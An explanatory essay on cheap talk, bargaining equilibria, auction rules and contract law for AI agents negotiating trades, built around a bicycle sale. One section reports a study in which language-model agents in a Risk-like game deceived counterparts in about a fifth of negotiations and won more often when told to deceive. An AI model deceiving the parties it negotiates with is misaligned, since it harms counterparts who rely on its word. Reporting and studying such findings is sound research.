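Suppose a repair shop's agent has inspected a customer's bicycle. The bicycle needs an amount of work *t*, from 0 (none) to 1 (a complete overhaul), and the customer initially considers every value equally likely. The customer wants to pay for exactly *t*. The shop wants to do slightly more, *t* + *b*, but not much more, because a customer who feels cheated won't return. Both sides know *b*, which is called the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the amount of work ordered and the amount that side wants.

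With a bias of 1/20, the shop's agent cannot credibly report the exact value of *t*. If the customer's agent believed exact figures, the shop would add 1/20 to each one. If the customer's agent then subtracted 1/20, the shop would add more. As Farrell and Rabin explain, talk can still work if the messages are coarse enough. If the shop's agent can exaggerate only by changing "a little work" to "a moderate amount", the exaggeration may be too large to be tempting.

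Each message must therefore stand for a range of values. The customer responds to a message by ordering the amount in the middle of its range. At a boundary between two ranges, the shop has to be equally happy with either message, or it would shade its report. If *a*₀, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are three successive boundaries, this means that *a*₁ + *b* lies halfway between the two amounts the customer would order:

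*a*₁ + *b* = ½ [ (*a*₀ + *a*₁)/2 + (*a*₁ + *a*₂)/2 ].

Rearranging gives

*a*₂ − *a*₁ = (*a*₁ − *a*₀) + 4*b*.

Each range must be wider than the one below it by 4*b*, which is 1/5 here. The three widths *w*, *w* + 1/5 and *w* + 2/5 must add up to 1, so *w* = 2/15 and the boundaries are at 2/15 and 7/15.

| Message | Actual work needed | Work the customer orders |
|---|---|---|
| "A little" | 0 to 2/15 | 1/15 |
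| "A moderate amount" | 2/15 to 7/15 | 3/10 |
| "A lot" | 7/15 to 1 | 11/15 |

A fourth message is impossible because, even if the first range had no width, the other three would need 1/5 + 2/5 + 3/5 = 6/5 of the scale. Of the three possible messages, "a lot" covers more than half of all cases, so the customer learns least about the most expensive repairs. As the bias grows, the number of usable messages falls. At a bias of 1/4 or more, the second range would have to be wider than the first by at least the whole scale, so the shop's agent can convey nothing.

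A protocol could include a field for the estimated work with two decimal places, but a sensible customer's agent would still learn only which of three ranges applied. More precision would require some way of checking the claim or a smaller bias, which a penalty for overestimates could produce. When a speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is, even coarse messages are useless. Farrell and Rabin's example is a job applicant who wants the more demanding, better-paid job regardless of ability. A seller describing a bicycle's condition to a buyer they will never meet again is in much the same position.

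### Talk before haggling over a price

Non-binding talk can matter even in bargaining over price, where every buyer would like to seem reluctant and every seller in no hurry. Farrell and Gibbons (1986) showed this in *Cheap Talk in Bargaining Games*, a working paper that led to a journal article in 1989. In their model, buyer and seller first say whether they are keen to trade and then name prices. Claiming to be keen weakens a party's position on price, but it also keeps the negotiation going, because the talks end if neither side claims to be keen.

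An invented example shows why a buyer might tell the truth. A buyer who says "I'm keen" has a 90% chance of getting the bicycle for $92, and one who says "I'm just looking" has a 40% chance of getting it for $86. A buyer whose limit is $100 gains an average of 0.9 × $8 = $7.20 by admitting to being keen and 0.4 × $14 = $5.60 by hiding it. For a buyer whose limit is $93, the figures are $0.90 and $2.80. The first buyer does better by sounding keen and the second by sounding doubtful, so the message tells the seller something about the buyer's limit, even though either buyer could have sent either message without penalty. The seller does not learn the exact limit, which would let the seller charge that amount and leave the buyer with no gain.

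Sellers in real markets appear to make a similar trade. *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) examined millions of online bargaining exchanges. Items listed at a multiple of $100 received offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. Backus and colleagues argue that some sellers choose round numbers to show that they will accept less for a quick sale. If so, a protocol that allowed only prices would still allow cheap talk, because the choice of price can itself be a message.

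Farrell and Rabin cite a 1995 bargaining experiment in which each side had private information. Subjects who could talk first achieved more of the possible gains than the theoretical maximum for purely self-interested players. Farrell and Rabin take this as a sign that some people tell the truth even when they have an incentive to lie. Training AI agents to be honest could bring a similar benefit, but an agent's counterpart would need a reason to believe that this particular agent was honest.

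### When breaking a promise pays

Some exchanges give both sides a reason to cheat, no matter what they have said. Imagine that the bicycle's buyer and seller live in different cities and have agreed on $90. The seller is supposed to ship the bicycle at the same time as the buyer sends the money, and neither can recover what they sent. The bicycle is worth $80 to the seller and $100 to the buyer. The seller's gain comes first in each cell.

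| | Buyer pays | Buyer does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller ships** | $10, $10 | −$80, $100 |
| **Seller does not ship** | $90, −$90 | $0, $0 |

If the buyer pays, the seller gains $90 by keeping the bicycle and only $10 by shipping it. If the buyer doesn't pay, keeping it avoids a loss of $80. The seller is better off keeping the bicycle either way, and by the same reasoning the buyer is better off not paying. Economists call such a choice dominant, and they call a game a prisoner's dilemma when both players' dominant choices leave them both worse off than if each had chosen otherwise.

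A promise to ship cannot change this if the two sides will never deal with each other again. It isn't self-signaling, because a dishonest seller also wants the buyer to pay, and it isn't self-committing, because the seller does better by breaking it even if the buyer believes it. In Aumann's game, by contrast, a company that expects the other to believe its promise has a reason to keep it. Charness included a prisoner's dilemma as a check on the Barcelona results, and the paper slips that had worked so well in the stag hunt had almost no effect. Players promised to cooperate in 79% of messages, but only 10% of all choices were cooperative.

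Evidence about past behavior can do more than talk. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* reports an experiment that compared messages with information about what players had done in the previous round. In games where theory gives no reason to believe a promise, the information about past actions worked better. For trades like the bicycle shipment, a channel that keeps a reliable record of each party's conduct would probably help more than one that only gives agents more room to talk. The other remedy is to make the promise binding.

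Repeated dealing also changes the incentives, because cheating today can cost a party its future business. Cooperation can then be an equilibrium, and talk can help the two sides choose it. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, tested this with 234 people at two British universities. In most sessions each person played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.2, a model from OpenAI. Both players earned 30 points per round if they cooperated and 17 if they both defected. A player who defected against a cooperator got 37 and left the other with nothing. After each round the game continued with probability 80%. A player who expects the other to stop cooperating for good after a single defection should cooperate if that probability is at least

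(37 − 30) / (37 − 17) = 35%,

so there was plenty of room for cooperation. But permanent defection was also an equilibrium.

Without chat, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds. One conversation before the first round raised this to 84%, and a conversation before every round raised it only to 85%. With chat before every round, people cooperated with each other about 8 percentage points less often than with GPT-5.2, although the difference had faded by the last few games.

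The effect of chat came from the people. GPT-5.2 opened by cooperating in roughly 90% or more of games, with or without chat. Cooperation broke down in 64% of the games without chat and 27% of those with a single conversation, and the person usually defected first. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that one conversation was enough because the model then did what it had said it would, so later conversations had little to repair.

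When a person or the model promised to cooperate as long as the other did, they kept the promise in 94% to 98% of the cases where the other cooperated. But players carried out only half of their threats to punish a defection. In theory, part of the reason is that punishing a partner can also hurt the punisher. An agent that relies on the other side's threats to enforce a deal may therefore find that they are not carried out.

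The sessions without chat took place in Birmingham and the other sessions with GPT-5.2 in Lancaster. The two groups of students may have differed, but probably not by enough to explain a difference of 35 percentage points. A more serious limitation is that the experiment never paired two agents. Two agents might both start by cooperating without chatting, so that talk would add little, or they might both defect as quickly as the people did.

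### One word between four models

Researchers have begun to run similar games in which every player is a language model. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four models from different developers (Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3) play a stag hunt. If all four hunted the stag, each got 10 points. Otherwise, the hare hunters got 3 points each and the stag hunters got nothing. In one condition, every model could broadcast a single non-binding word before choosing.

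Cooperation was 0% without the word and 96.7% with it. The models quickly settled on "stag", which made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds. Words such as "together" worked less well, perhaps because they do not name an action. In another version, groups made up of two pairs of models, each pair from the same family, cooperated 52.2% of the time without messages and 100% with them. The higher baseline may mean that models from the same family can guess each other's choices without talking. A channel between developers would connect models from different companies, which seem to need messages more.

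Theory would predict these results, because coordinating through talk is easy in this game. A hare hunter gets 3 points whatever the others do, so a model that plans to hunt hare gains nothing by luring others to the stag. Aumann's objection therefore does not apply, just as it did not in the Manchester game in which people reached 70%. The risk is also smaller than in Aumann's game. Hunting the stag gives a higher expected score than hunting hare if the chance that all three others will join exceeds 30%.

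The instructions may also have contributed. Madmoun and Lahlou told the models that the word was meant to help them coordinate with the others, and that sentence alone might have suggested hunting the stag. The prompts also called the game a stag hunt, which the models had probably read about in training. A fairer test would use an unfamiliar story and give the group without messages an equally encouraging prompt.

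The same models did worse with messages in a game that rewarded cheating. Each of four players received 20 tokens per round and could put any number into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so a player got back only 0.4 tokens for each one contributed. Players could also pay to punish each other. Messages raised the share of tokens contributed from 48% to 71%, but average earnings fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents that announced cooperative intentions became targets for exploitation and punishment.

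When the experimenters multiplied the pot by 4, messages raised contributions from 55% to 100% and earnings from 457.9 to 480 tokens. At this multiplier, players got back every token they contributed, and the other players gained too. Three OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, went from 0% to 100% cooperation. With the less generous multiplier, messages made the agents cooperate more but earn less, so neither how cooperative agents sound nor how much they contribute is a reliable measure of a channel.

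### Steadier play in repeated games

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, ran a far larger experiment on smaller models. They tested Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2, four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each of 19,200 pairings, two agents running on the same model played ten rounds of one of four games. The games included a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and Harmony, in which cooperating was the best choice whatever the other agent did. The prompts described each game in one of six settings, such as business or international relations. In half of the pairings, each agent sent a one-sentence message to the other before every round.

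The main measure was how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Messages reduced this rate from 63.8% to 18.9%. They made play significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting tested, and less steady in five. All five had a social or team setting.

Much of this improvement came from stopping Qwen and Granite from alternating between the two actions. Without messages, both models switched more than 90% of the time, usually alternating from start to finish, even in Harmony, where alternating makes no sense. Explaining why a model would stop doing this doesn't require an economic theory of communication. For Gemma and Falcon, which didn't alternate this way, messages reduced switching by only 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points.

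In a follow-up test, Lorè and colleagues replayed individual decisions but replaced the partner's latest sentence, which helps separate the effect of a message's meaning from the effect of having any text at all. For Qwen, the real sentence lowered the expected rate of switching by 12.9 points compared with no message, while four irrelevant statements, starting with the fact that the sky is blue, lowered it by 7.4 points. For Falcon, the irrelevant text lowered it slightly more than the real message did. But when the researchers presented the same irrelevant text as a message from the partner, switching became more likely in all four models. The models evidently responded to both who was speaking and what they said, although some of the benefit came from text unrelated to the game.

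Messages also raised the agents' share of cooperative choices in the prisoner's dilemma from 58.6% to 82.1%, and their average earnings from 2.34 to 2.74 points per round. The agents played ten rounds without knowing when the game would end, so cooperation could have been a reasonable choice in theory, as it could have been for the people who played against GPT-5.2.

The stag hunt in this experiment did satisfy Aumann's condition, since an agent that played safe earned 3 points if the other cooperated and 1 if it did not. Joint cooperation rose from 55.9% to 82.5% of rounds. But the risk was small. Mutual cooperation earned each agent 5 points, so cooperating was worthwhile if the probability that the other agent would cooperate was above 1/3. In Aumann's example that threshold is 7/8, and neither this experiment nor the one with four large models came near it. Companies that must spend heavily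 on a joint project before seeing whether the other side has done so would be closer to Aumann's case.

### Where models trust too much, or lie

A one-round prisoner's dilemma is a better test of excessive trust, because cooperating cannot earn cooperation in later rounds. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) includes such games in a study of GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers gave each agent a cooperative or selfish personality and ran the games in English, Arabic and Vietnamese, both without messages and with one message from each agent per round.

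Messages made Llama more cooperative in both one-round and repeated games in Arabic, and in most of the games in English. In the one-round games, this is more trust than theory predicts. In Vietnamese, messages made Llama less cooperative, and they slightly reduced GPT-4o's cooperation in all three languages. The payoffs were the same in every language, so incentives cannot explain these differences. A firm that tests its agent's resistance to empty promises in English cannot assume the results will hold for a supplier who writes in Vietnamese.

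Buscemi and colleagues also tested a game in which both agents wanted to make the same choice but preferred different ones, as in the dispute over the handover place. Messages did not reliably help. In repeated games GPT-4o coordinated better without them, and Llama's results again depended on the language. Farrell's analysis predicts incomplete coordination in such a game, but not that talking will make it worse. Coordination could get worse if each agent keeps arguing for its own preference, but the experiment's averages were too unstable to establish the cause.

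In all these games, agents choose one of two actions or a number of tokens, and the prompt states the payoffs. Agents negotiating a supply contract, by contrast, have to work out what they would lose if a promise failed and which promises are worth asking for. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) came somewhat closer to this with a game of conquest based on the board game *Risk*. Four players had secret objectives and saw only part of the map. They could make private deals, such as promising to send troops or not to attack, but the game did not enforce them. The players were six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.2, and 40 people who each played against three models at a time.

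Talk helped here even though it was not binding. Agents that could negotiate won 22.2% of their games, compared with 12.3% for those that could not. The models kept 70.2% of their agreements and the people 65.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the models were more accommodating than the people. They accepted the first proposal without a counteroffer in 67.6% of their deals, compared with 56.3% for people, and were much more willing to promise military support. Some of this may come from training models to be helpful assistants, which may be a drawback in an agent that is supposed to get a good price.

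O'Neill and colleagues also compared the agents' messages to each other with the reasons they recorded privately, and found deception in 20.2% of negotiations. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest players, kept 77.7% of its agreements but deceived its counterpart in 31.2% of negotiations. An agent with a good record of keeping its word can therefore mislead others about its plans. When the researchers instructed agents to deceive when necessary, their win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%, so principals competing over a channel that carries only non-binding talk would have a reason to give their agents the same instruction.

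## How an offer is structured, checked and made binding

An offer differs from non-binding talk because the other side can turn it into a deal by accepting it. Agents need rules about who may make an offer, what counts as a reply and when the negotiation ends. These rules can change the price, but ensuring that both sides pay and deliver takes further safeguards and, as a last resort, contract law.

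### Taking turns

Economists usually model haggling as alternating offers. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analyzed two players who must divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes the next proposal. No other reply is allowed, so a tentative answer such as "I might manage $95" is not a valid move. Bargaining continues until one player accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds.

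Players settle because delay is costly. Suppose a dollar in the next round is worth only *d*₁ dollars now to the side that proposes first, and *d*₂ dollars to the other side. A value close to 1 means a patient party. For the bicycle, the pie is the $20 between the seller's minimum of $80 and the buyer's limit of $100. Let the seller propose first. Call the share that the seller keeps on the seller's turns *x*, and the share that the buyer keeps on the buyer's turns *y*. The buyer will accept anything at least as good as waiting one round for *y*, so the seller needs to leave the buyer only *d*₂*y*. The same reasoning holds when the buyer proposes:

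*x* = 1 − *d*₂*y* and *y* = 1 − *d*₁*x*.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

*x* = (1 − *d*₂) / (1 − *d*₁*d*₂).

If both values are 0.9, the seller's share is 0.1/0.19, or 52.6%. That is $10.53 of the $20, so the seller asks $90.53 and the buyer accepts at once. The buyer gains $9.47, which is what waiting for the next turn would be worth (0.9 × $10.53).

A party loses more money by being impatient than by going second. If the buyer needs a bicycle by tomorrow and has a value of 0.8, while the seller's stays at 0.9, the seller's share rises to 71.4% and the price to $94.29. An agent can therefore lose money for its principal by revealing a deadline, even if it keeps the $100 limit secret. The advantage of going first almost disappears when software can exchange offers in seconds. With both values at 0.99, the price is $90.05.

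A deadline changes this. Suppose both values are 0.9 again, but the rules allow only two proposals, the seller's and then the buyer's. In the last round the buyer could take the whole $20, which is worth $18 now, so the seller has to open at $82. If the rules allow a third proposal, the seller makes the last one and can open at $98.20, over $16 more. A protocol that fixes a deadline at the start, as some proposed rulebooks do, should therefore allow many rounds or leave the final turn to chance.

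Rubinstein also considered players who pay a fixed cost for each round. If the first proposer's cost is lower, that player gets the entire pie. A seller's agent that spent one cent per round on computing could in theory extract the full $100 from a buyer whose agent spent two cents. This outcome is unrealistic. The prediction is so extreme because the model assumes that each side knows everything about the other, including reservation prices and the cost of waiting. That assumption also explains why the players never fail to agree.

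### When each side's limit is private

Agents on a real channel would not know each other's limits. *Bargaining With Two-Sided Incomplete Information* extends the alternating-offers model to this case, in which neither side can be sure that there is any surplus to divide. The extended model still has an equilibrium, which is unique except in special cases. But players must learn about each other from offers and refusals, and a player with much to gain may refuse an offer to look like one with little to gain.

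Better rules cannot remove this problem entirely. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary procedure that pays for itself can secure every worthwhile deal between one buyer and one seller of a single item. Their theorem has several conditions:

- Each side knows its own value for the item but not the other's.
- The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a continuous range.
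- The ranges overlap, so nobody can tell in advance whether a sale is worthwhile.
- Both sides care only about their expected gain, and either may refuse to take part after learning its own value.
- No outsider puts in money.

A buyer will truthfully state the most it would pay if the price does not depend on its answer, for instance if it pays the seller's stated minimum of $80. Likewise, a seller will truthfully state the least it would accept if it receives the buyer's stated maximum of $100. If both rules apply, someone has to contribute the $20 difference on every such sale. Entry fees could raise the money, but they would drive away parties who expect to gain little. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other scheme avoids this problem.

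To illustrate the loss, suppose the seller's minimum and the buyer's limit can each be anything from $60 to $120, with every value equally likely. Each side submits one sealed price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out an equilibrium for this procedure, also in 1983. In it, a buyer with a limit of $100 bids $91.67, a seller with a minimum of $80 asks $88.33, and they trade at $90. But a buyer with a limit of $90 bids only $85, which is below the same seller's $88.33, so they miss a trade that would have gained them $10 in total.

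In this equilibrium, the parties trade only if the surplus is at least $15. They miss the 44% of worthwhile sales with the smallest surplus but still collect 84% of the possible gains. For this spread of values, no voluntary procedure without a subsidy does better on average.

Hiding the limits with cryptography does not prevent these losses, because an agent can lie to an encrypted procedure as easily as to a counterpart, and for the same reason. The losses shrink when many buyers and sellers trade in one market, and they can vanish if everybody knows that the buyer always values the item more, because a fixed price is then enough. The theorem would also not apply to agents that reported their limits honestly even against their own interests, but each principal would gain by using an agent that misstated its limit. A standard channel cannot save every deal, so it should aim to lose fewer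 than free haggling does.

### Checking messages before delivery

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Wael Albayaydh and Rui Zhao, August 2026) proposes a way to enforce bargaining rules. A program between the two agents logs everything and reads each message before it arrives. If a message breaks a firm rule, for example by referring to a deadline that has passed, the program returns it to the sender with an error. If a message is allowed but looks like a mistake, such as an offer worse for the sender than its previous one, the program adds a note and passes it on.

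Albayaydh and Zhao tested the idea on two open models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout. Two agents had to divide 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent valued A at 2 points per unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. Giving each agent all of its preferred good produces 400 points in total, while splitting both goods equally produces 300, or 75% of the maximum. Each model completed 30 trials in free dialogue, 30 with structured offers, and 30 with both structured offers and the checker.

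| Model | Condition | Deals reached | Average value (% of maximum) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free dialogue | about 97% | 75.3 | 10.2 |
| | Structured | 100% | 75.8 | 15.2 |
| | Structured and checked | 100% | 78.2 | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free dialogue | 93.3% | 76.1 | 9.3 |
| | Structured | 100% | 83.5 | 6.6 |
| | Structured and checked | 100% | 82.8 | 5.8 |

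The average values cover only trials that the software scored as deals. In free dialogue, both models did little better than an equal split.

The gain from structured offers was small. The number of deals differed by one in 30 trials for Llama 3.1 and two in 30 for Llama 4 Scout, which could easily be luck. Structured offers helped Llama 4 Scout find better trades, by about 7 percentage points, but did almost nothing for Llama 3.1. Checking the messages changed the average by 2.4 points for one model and −0.7 for the other, and neither change is distinguishable from chance. The checker's clearest benefit was nearly halving the spread of Llama 3.1's results. Albayaydh and Zhao see the same effect in Llama 4 Scout, but the drop there is too small to count as evidence.

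One rule looks mistaken. Each offer states the share of a good that the sender wants, and the two sides' latest demands for that good cannot total more than 100%. Read literally, this prevents an agent from asking for 60% of a good after its counterpart has asked for 70%, yet most haggling starts with incompatible demands like these. The rule about repeated concessions is also odd, since a seller who moved from $95 to $92 to $90 would have to explain normal price cuts.

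The strongest argument for structured offers is that software can misread whether a free dialogue ended in a deal. In the experiment, the software first recorded three failures in 30 trials for Llama 3.1, but the researchers read those transcripts and found that two had ended in agreement. In one, an agent had stated the agreed split without using the word "ACCEPT", and in the other the word was on the wrong line. In the third, an agent had written "ACCEPT" after a new proposal of its own. A payment service would face the same problem. Separate messages for offering and accepting solve it, even if they don't improve the terms of the deal.

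The checker cannot detect a lie that follows the rules, such as an invented rival buyer offering $95. Both models are much weaker than the leading agents of late 2026, and Albayaydh and Zhao never paired one with the other. Stronger models might need structure less, but different models might misunderstand each other more often, which would make it more useful.

### An auction that rewards the truth

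A seller with several buyers can use rules under which each buyer does best by bidding the most it would be willing to pay. In a sealed-bid auction of the kind William Vickrey analyzed in 1961, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Albayaydh and Zhao gave three agents different values for the item, such as 40, 65 and 90. In that case, the agent with 90 should win and pay 65.

A bidder's bid determines only whether it wins, since the price depends on the other bids. Suppose the agent that values the item at 90 bid 75 and a rival bid 80. The agent would lose an item it could have won at a profit of 10. If it bid 100 and a rival bid 95, it would win but pay 5 more than the item is worth to it. Bidding 90 avoids both mistakes, whatever the rivals do.

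The right agent won in all 30 trials with each model. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time, but Llama 3.1 did so only once (3.3% of trials), and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. These errors cost nothing because even the lowest bid was above the rival's 65, but some would have lost to a rival bidding 80. Albayaydh and Zhao point out that looking only at the winners would have hidden this difference, and that a company that replaces the model behind its agent could change how it bids without noticing. A proof that honest bidding is the best strategy covers only the auction's rules, so anyone who relies on it still has to test how the model bids.

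The auction also needs an honest auctioneer. Under the proposed message rules, each bidder first sends a hash, a short code computed from its bid and a random number, and later reveals both. The hash keeps the bid secret until then and makes any change to it detectable. It does not stop an auctioneer from entering a fake bidder at 89, which would raise the winner's price from 65 to 89. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result also still applies, because a seller with a private minimum can gain by overstating it.

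Albayaydh and Zhao tried one harder problem, in which three agents had to agree on who would do each of five tasks. Each agent knew only its own costs, and all three had to name the same assignment within six rounds. The agents succeeded in 1 of 24 trials, with an assignment that achieved 52.2% of the possible value. The researchers ran out of computing quota before they could test the structured conditions. A programming oversight had also given the dialogue that was meant to be free the same strict format as the other conditions. The result suggests that deals among three or more parties may be hard to reach, but it cannot show whether rules help.

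### From an accepted price to a commitment

After the buyer's agent has accepted $90, each principal may still be tempted to cheat. In the earlier example of a bicycle sent between cities, a seller who had been paid gained $80 more by keeping the bicycle than by shipping it. A commitment has to remove that temptation or penalize cheating.

Nobody can enforce a promise against an unknown party, so the first step is to identify the parties. A signed Agent Card makes it hard for a stranger to pose as a well-known bicycle shop. But the signing key may belong to the developer or a marketplace, leaving the person who owes $90 unnamed. Thieves can also steal keys, and a cheat can abandon one name and register another.

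A mandate defines what an agent may agree to. Suppose the buyer has signed "one second-hand bicycle, no more than $100, by Friday". A seller who can read this knows that a deal at $90 is authorized, but also learns the buyer's limit. To hide the limit, a service could keep the mandate private and confirm only whether a given price is within it. The seller's agent could still narrow down the limit by asking about $95, $97 and $99 in turn, so the service should answer only about a price that the buyer's agent has already accepted. The service should also count purchases, or the buyer's agent could buy two bicycles on one mandate. A mandate does not prevent a bad deal within its limits, such as $99 for a bicycle with a cracked frame.

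If the two sides later disagree about the price, they need a record that neither could have altered unnoticed. The usual method is to give each entry a hash computed from its contents and the previous entry's hash. Changing "$90" to "$95" then changes that entry's hash and all the later ones. A party with the only copy can still recompute the entire chain, so the method works only if the other side has kept an earlier hash or both have signed the entries. A2A does not provide such a record. Its traceability extension labels requests so that engineers can follow them between systems, but Kang and Diponegoro found that it does not define a tamper-evident log.

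Even an unaltered record can contain false statements. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants updated audit standards for logs that AI systems generate. It warns that without them, automated purchasing could repeat the kind of accounting failure in which poor documentation concealed misconduct at Enron.

Escrow removes the seller's incentive to cheat. The buyer pays $90 to a third party, which releases the money when the bicycle arrives and returns it if the seller never ships. The seller then gains nothing by keeping the bicycle and $10 by shipping it. But the escrow service must find out what happened, and a tracking number shows only that a parcel arrived, not that it contained the right bicycle in the promised condition. Fees also come out of the $20 surplus, so a fee of more than $20 makes the sale pointless. Alternatively, the parties could put down deposits that they forfeit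 if they cheat, but the seller's would have to exceed $80, which is a lot of money to tie up for a $10 gain.

Developers can also automate the last step, so that a program pays the seller as soon as the carrier's system reports delivery. They do this so that neither principal can back out, but the program will also pay if the report is false or if an agent agreed to the price by mistake.

Reputation works without anybody holding money. The draft Ethereum standard ERC-8004 includes a registry where clients can give an agent signed scores and another where independent validators can vouch for its work. A good name protects the buyer only if it is worth more to the seller than one act of cheating. Take a seller who gains $10 from each honest sale and could take $90 once by not shipping, after which nobody would buy again. If each future sale is worth a fraction *d* of the one before it, honesty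 pays when

10 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 90,

which means that *d* must be at least 8/9. A shop with regular customers may meet this condition, but someone clearing out a garage will not. A patient cheat can collect good scores on cheap items and then disappear after an expensive sale. Scores are also attached to an agent's name, so they may say little about its behavior after the developer installs a new model.

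### When the law holds a principal to the deal

Contract law can make an accepted offer binding without any of these devices, but they make it easier to prove what happened. The main US statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it, and it applies alongside both federal law on electronic signatures and the commercial code that governs sales.

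The Act covers "electronic agents", programs that people use to start or answer a transaction without reviewing each action. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI shopping agents can probably enter binding contracts under this definition. Two such agents can form a contract with each other "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, in the words of the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*. The intention needed for a contract comes from the person's decision to program and use the agent. The Act treats the agent as that person's tool, so its messages count as the person's own.

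But the Act leaves the definition of an offer to ordinary contract law, under which a message is an offer if a reasonable person would have understood it as one. At common law, a counteroffer ends the offer it answers. If the buyer's agent offers $85 and the seller's agent replies "$95", the seller can no longer accept the $85. An expiry date does not always keep an offer open. In most US states, a private seller who offers the bicycle at $90 "until Friday" can withdraw the offer on Wednesday, unless the buyer has paid to keep it open. A merchant who makes the same promise in a signed record generally cannot withdraw it early. A protocol could mark offers as revocable or firm, but its terms would have to give the label legal effect.

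An offer's format can also affect whether a court will enforce the deal. Sales of goods for $500 or more generally need a written record that states a quantity, and an electronic message qualifies. If an agent agrees to buy "widgets" without saying how many, the deal may be unenforceable. A required quantity field would prevent this. A sender that stops the recipient from storing or printing a record also cannot enforce that record against the recipient, so a seller whose platform hid the negotiation history from the buyer's agent might be unable to enforce those records against the buyer.

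For international trade, the United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL, 2025) has published a Model Law on Automated Contracting, with an accompanying guide, that countries can adopt as legislation. Under the Model Law, a court may not reject a contract merely because no person reviewed the automated steps or because its terms are written in computer code. According to the guide, automated systems are tools with no will or legal personality of their own.

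The Model Law attributes an automated action according to whatever procedure the parties have agreed on, which may be in the rules of a platform they have both joined. If they have not agreed on a procedure, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system to perform it. A judge can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The terms of use of a standard channel could therefore specify to whom an acceptance is attributed.

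UNCITRAL's September overview of the states that have enacted its model laws has no column for this one, which suggests but does not prove that no state has enacted it (UNCITRAL, 2026). Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a template intended to help Commonwealth countries adopt it together with other recent UNCITRAL texts. Companies can also write similar rules into their own contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted terms for this in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, but the European Law Institute had not approved them as of May 2026.

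### Errors and exceeded mandates

The US Act's right to undo a mistake covers only an individual's error in dealing with somebody else's agent, so it doesn't apply when two agents bargain. For example, a person who types 10 bicycles instead of 1 when buying from a shop's agent can undo the order if the agent offered no chance to catch or correct the error. The person must report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. The Future of Privacy Forum describes this right more broadly, as though it covered purchases that a shopper's own agent makes.

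Under a different provision, if two parties agreed on a procedure for detecting changes or errors in transmission and only one followed it, that party can avoid the effect of a faulty message that the procedure would have caught. A channel that required each agent to repeat the final price before acceptance might qualify. If "$90" became "$900" in transmission and only the buyer's agent had followed the procedure, the buyer would not have to pay $900.

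When an agent itself makes a mistake, US courts apply the general law of mistake. Under an optional article of UNCITRAL's Model Law, the other side may not rely on an automated action if the agent's principal could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known that the principal did not expect it. If the seller's agent offers the $90 bicycle for $9, the buyer should realize that something is wrong and probably could not insist on the price. At $82, the buyer would have no reason for suspicion, and the seller would have to deliver. The parties can agree on a different rule, so a channel's terms could make even the $9 sale final.

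It is harder to say what a buyer "knew" when only software saw the message. UNCITRAL considered a rule on this but left the matter to judges. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced the question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault on a trading platform caused cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market price. The platform reversed the trades, which the court held it had no right to do. The court judged the winning side's knowledge by what the programmer of its trading software had known. That software followed fixed rules, but the developer of a language-model agent cannot foresee each message. A court would therefore have to decide whether the agent's own reasoning, which may contain the words "this must be an error", counts as its principal's knowledge.

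An agent may also work properly and still exceed its mandate, for example by agreeing to $105 when the buyer's limit was $100. With human agents, the legal question is what authority the principal gave. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that this authority includes implied authority to do what the agent reasonably thinks the task requires. Ostensible authority arises when the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably rely on the agent. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), principals who want to escape a deal usually argue that the agent was never theirs or that it exceeded its limits.

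The second argument is weak if the limit was secret. A buyer who connects an agent to a marketplace and a payment account makes the agent look authorized, and a seller who doesn't know about the $100 limit can reasonably accept $105. If the seller has seen the mandate, the seller can no longer reasonably rely on the agent's word. Showing the limit therefore protects the buyer legally but weakens the buyer's position on price.

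A human agent who exceeds their authority can be personally liable, but a program has no money to pay damages. The loss falls on the principal or the other party unless one of them can recover it from the developer, and UNCITRAL's Model Law leaves that claim to other law. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that providers use contract terms to make users responsible for transactions, though courts might refuse to enforce the most one-sided terms. Providers also add confirmation prompts, spending limits and logs.

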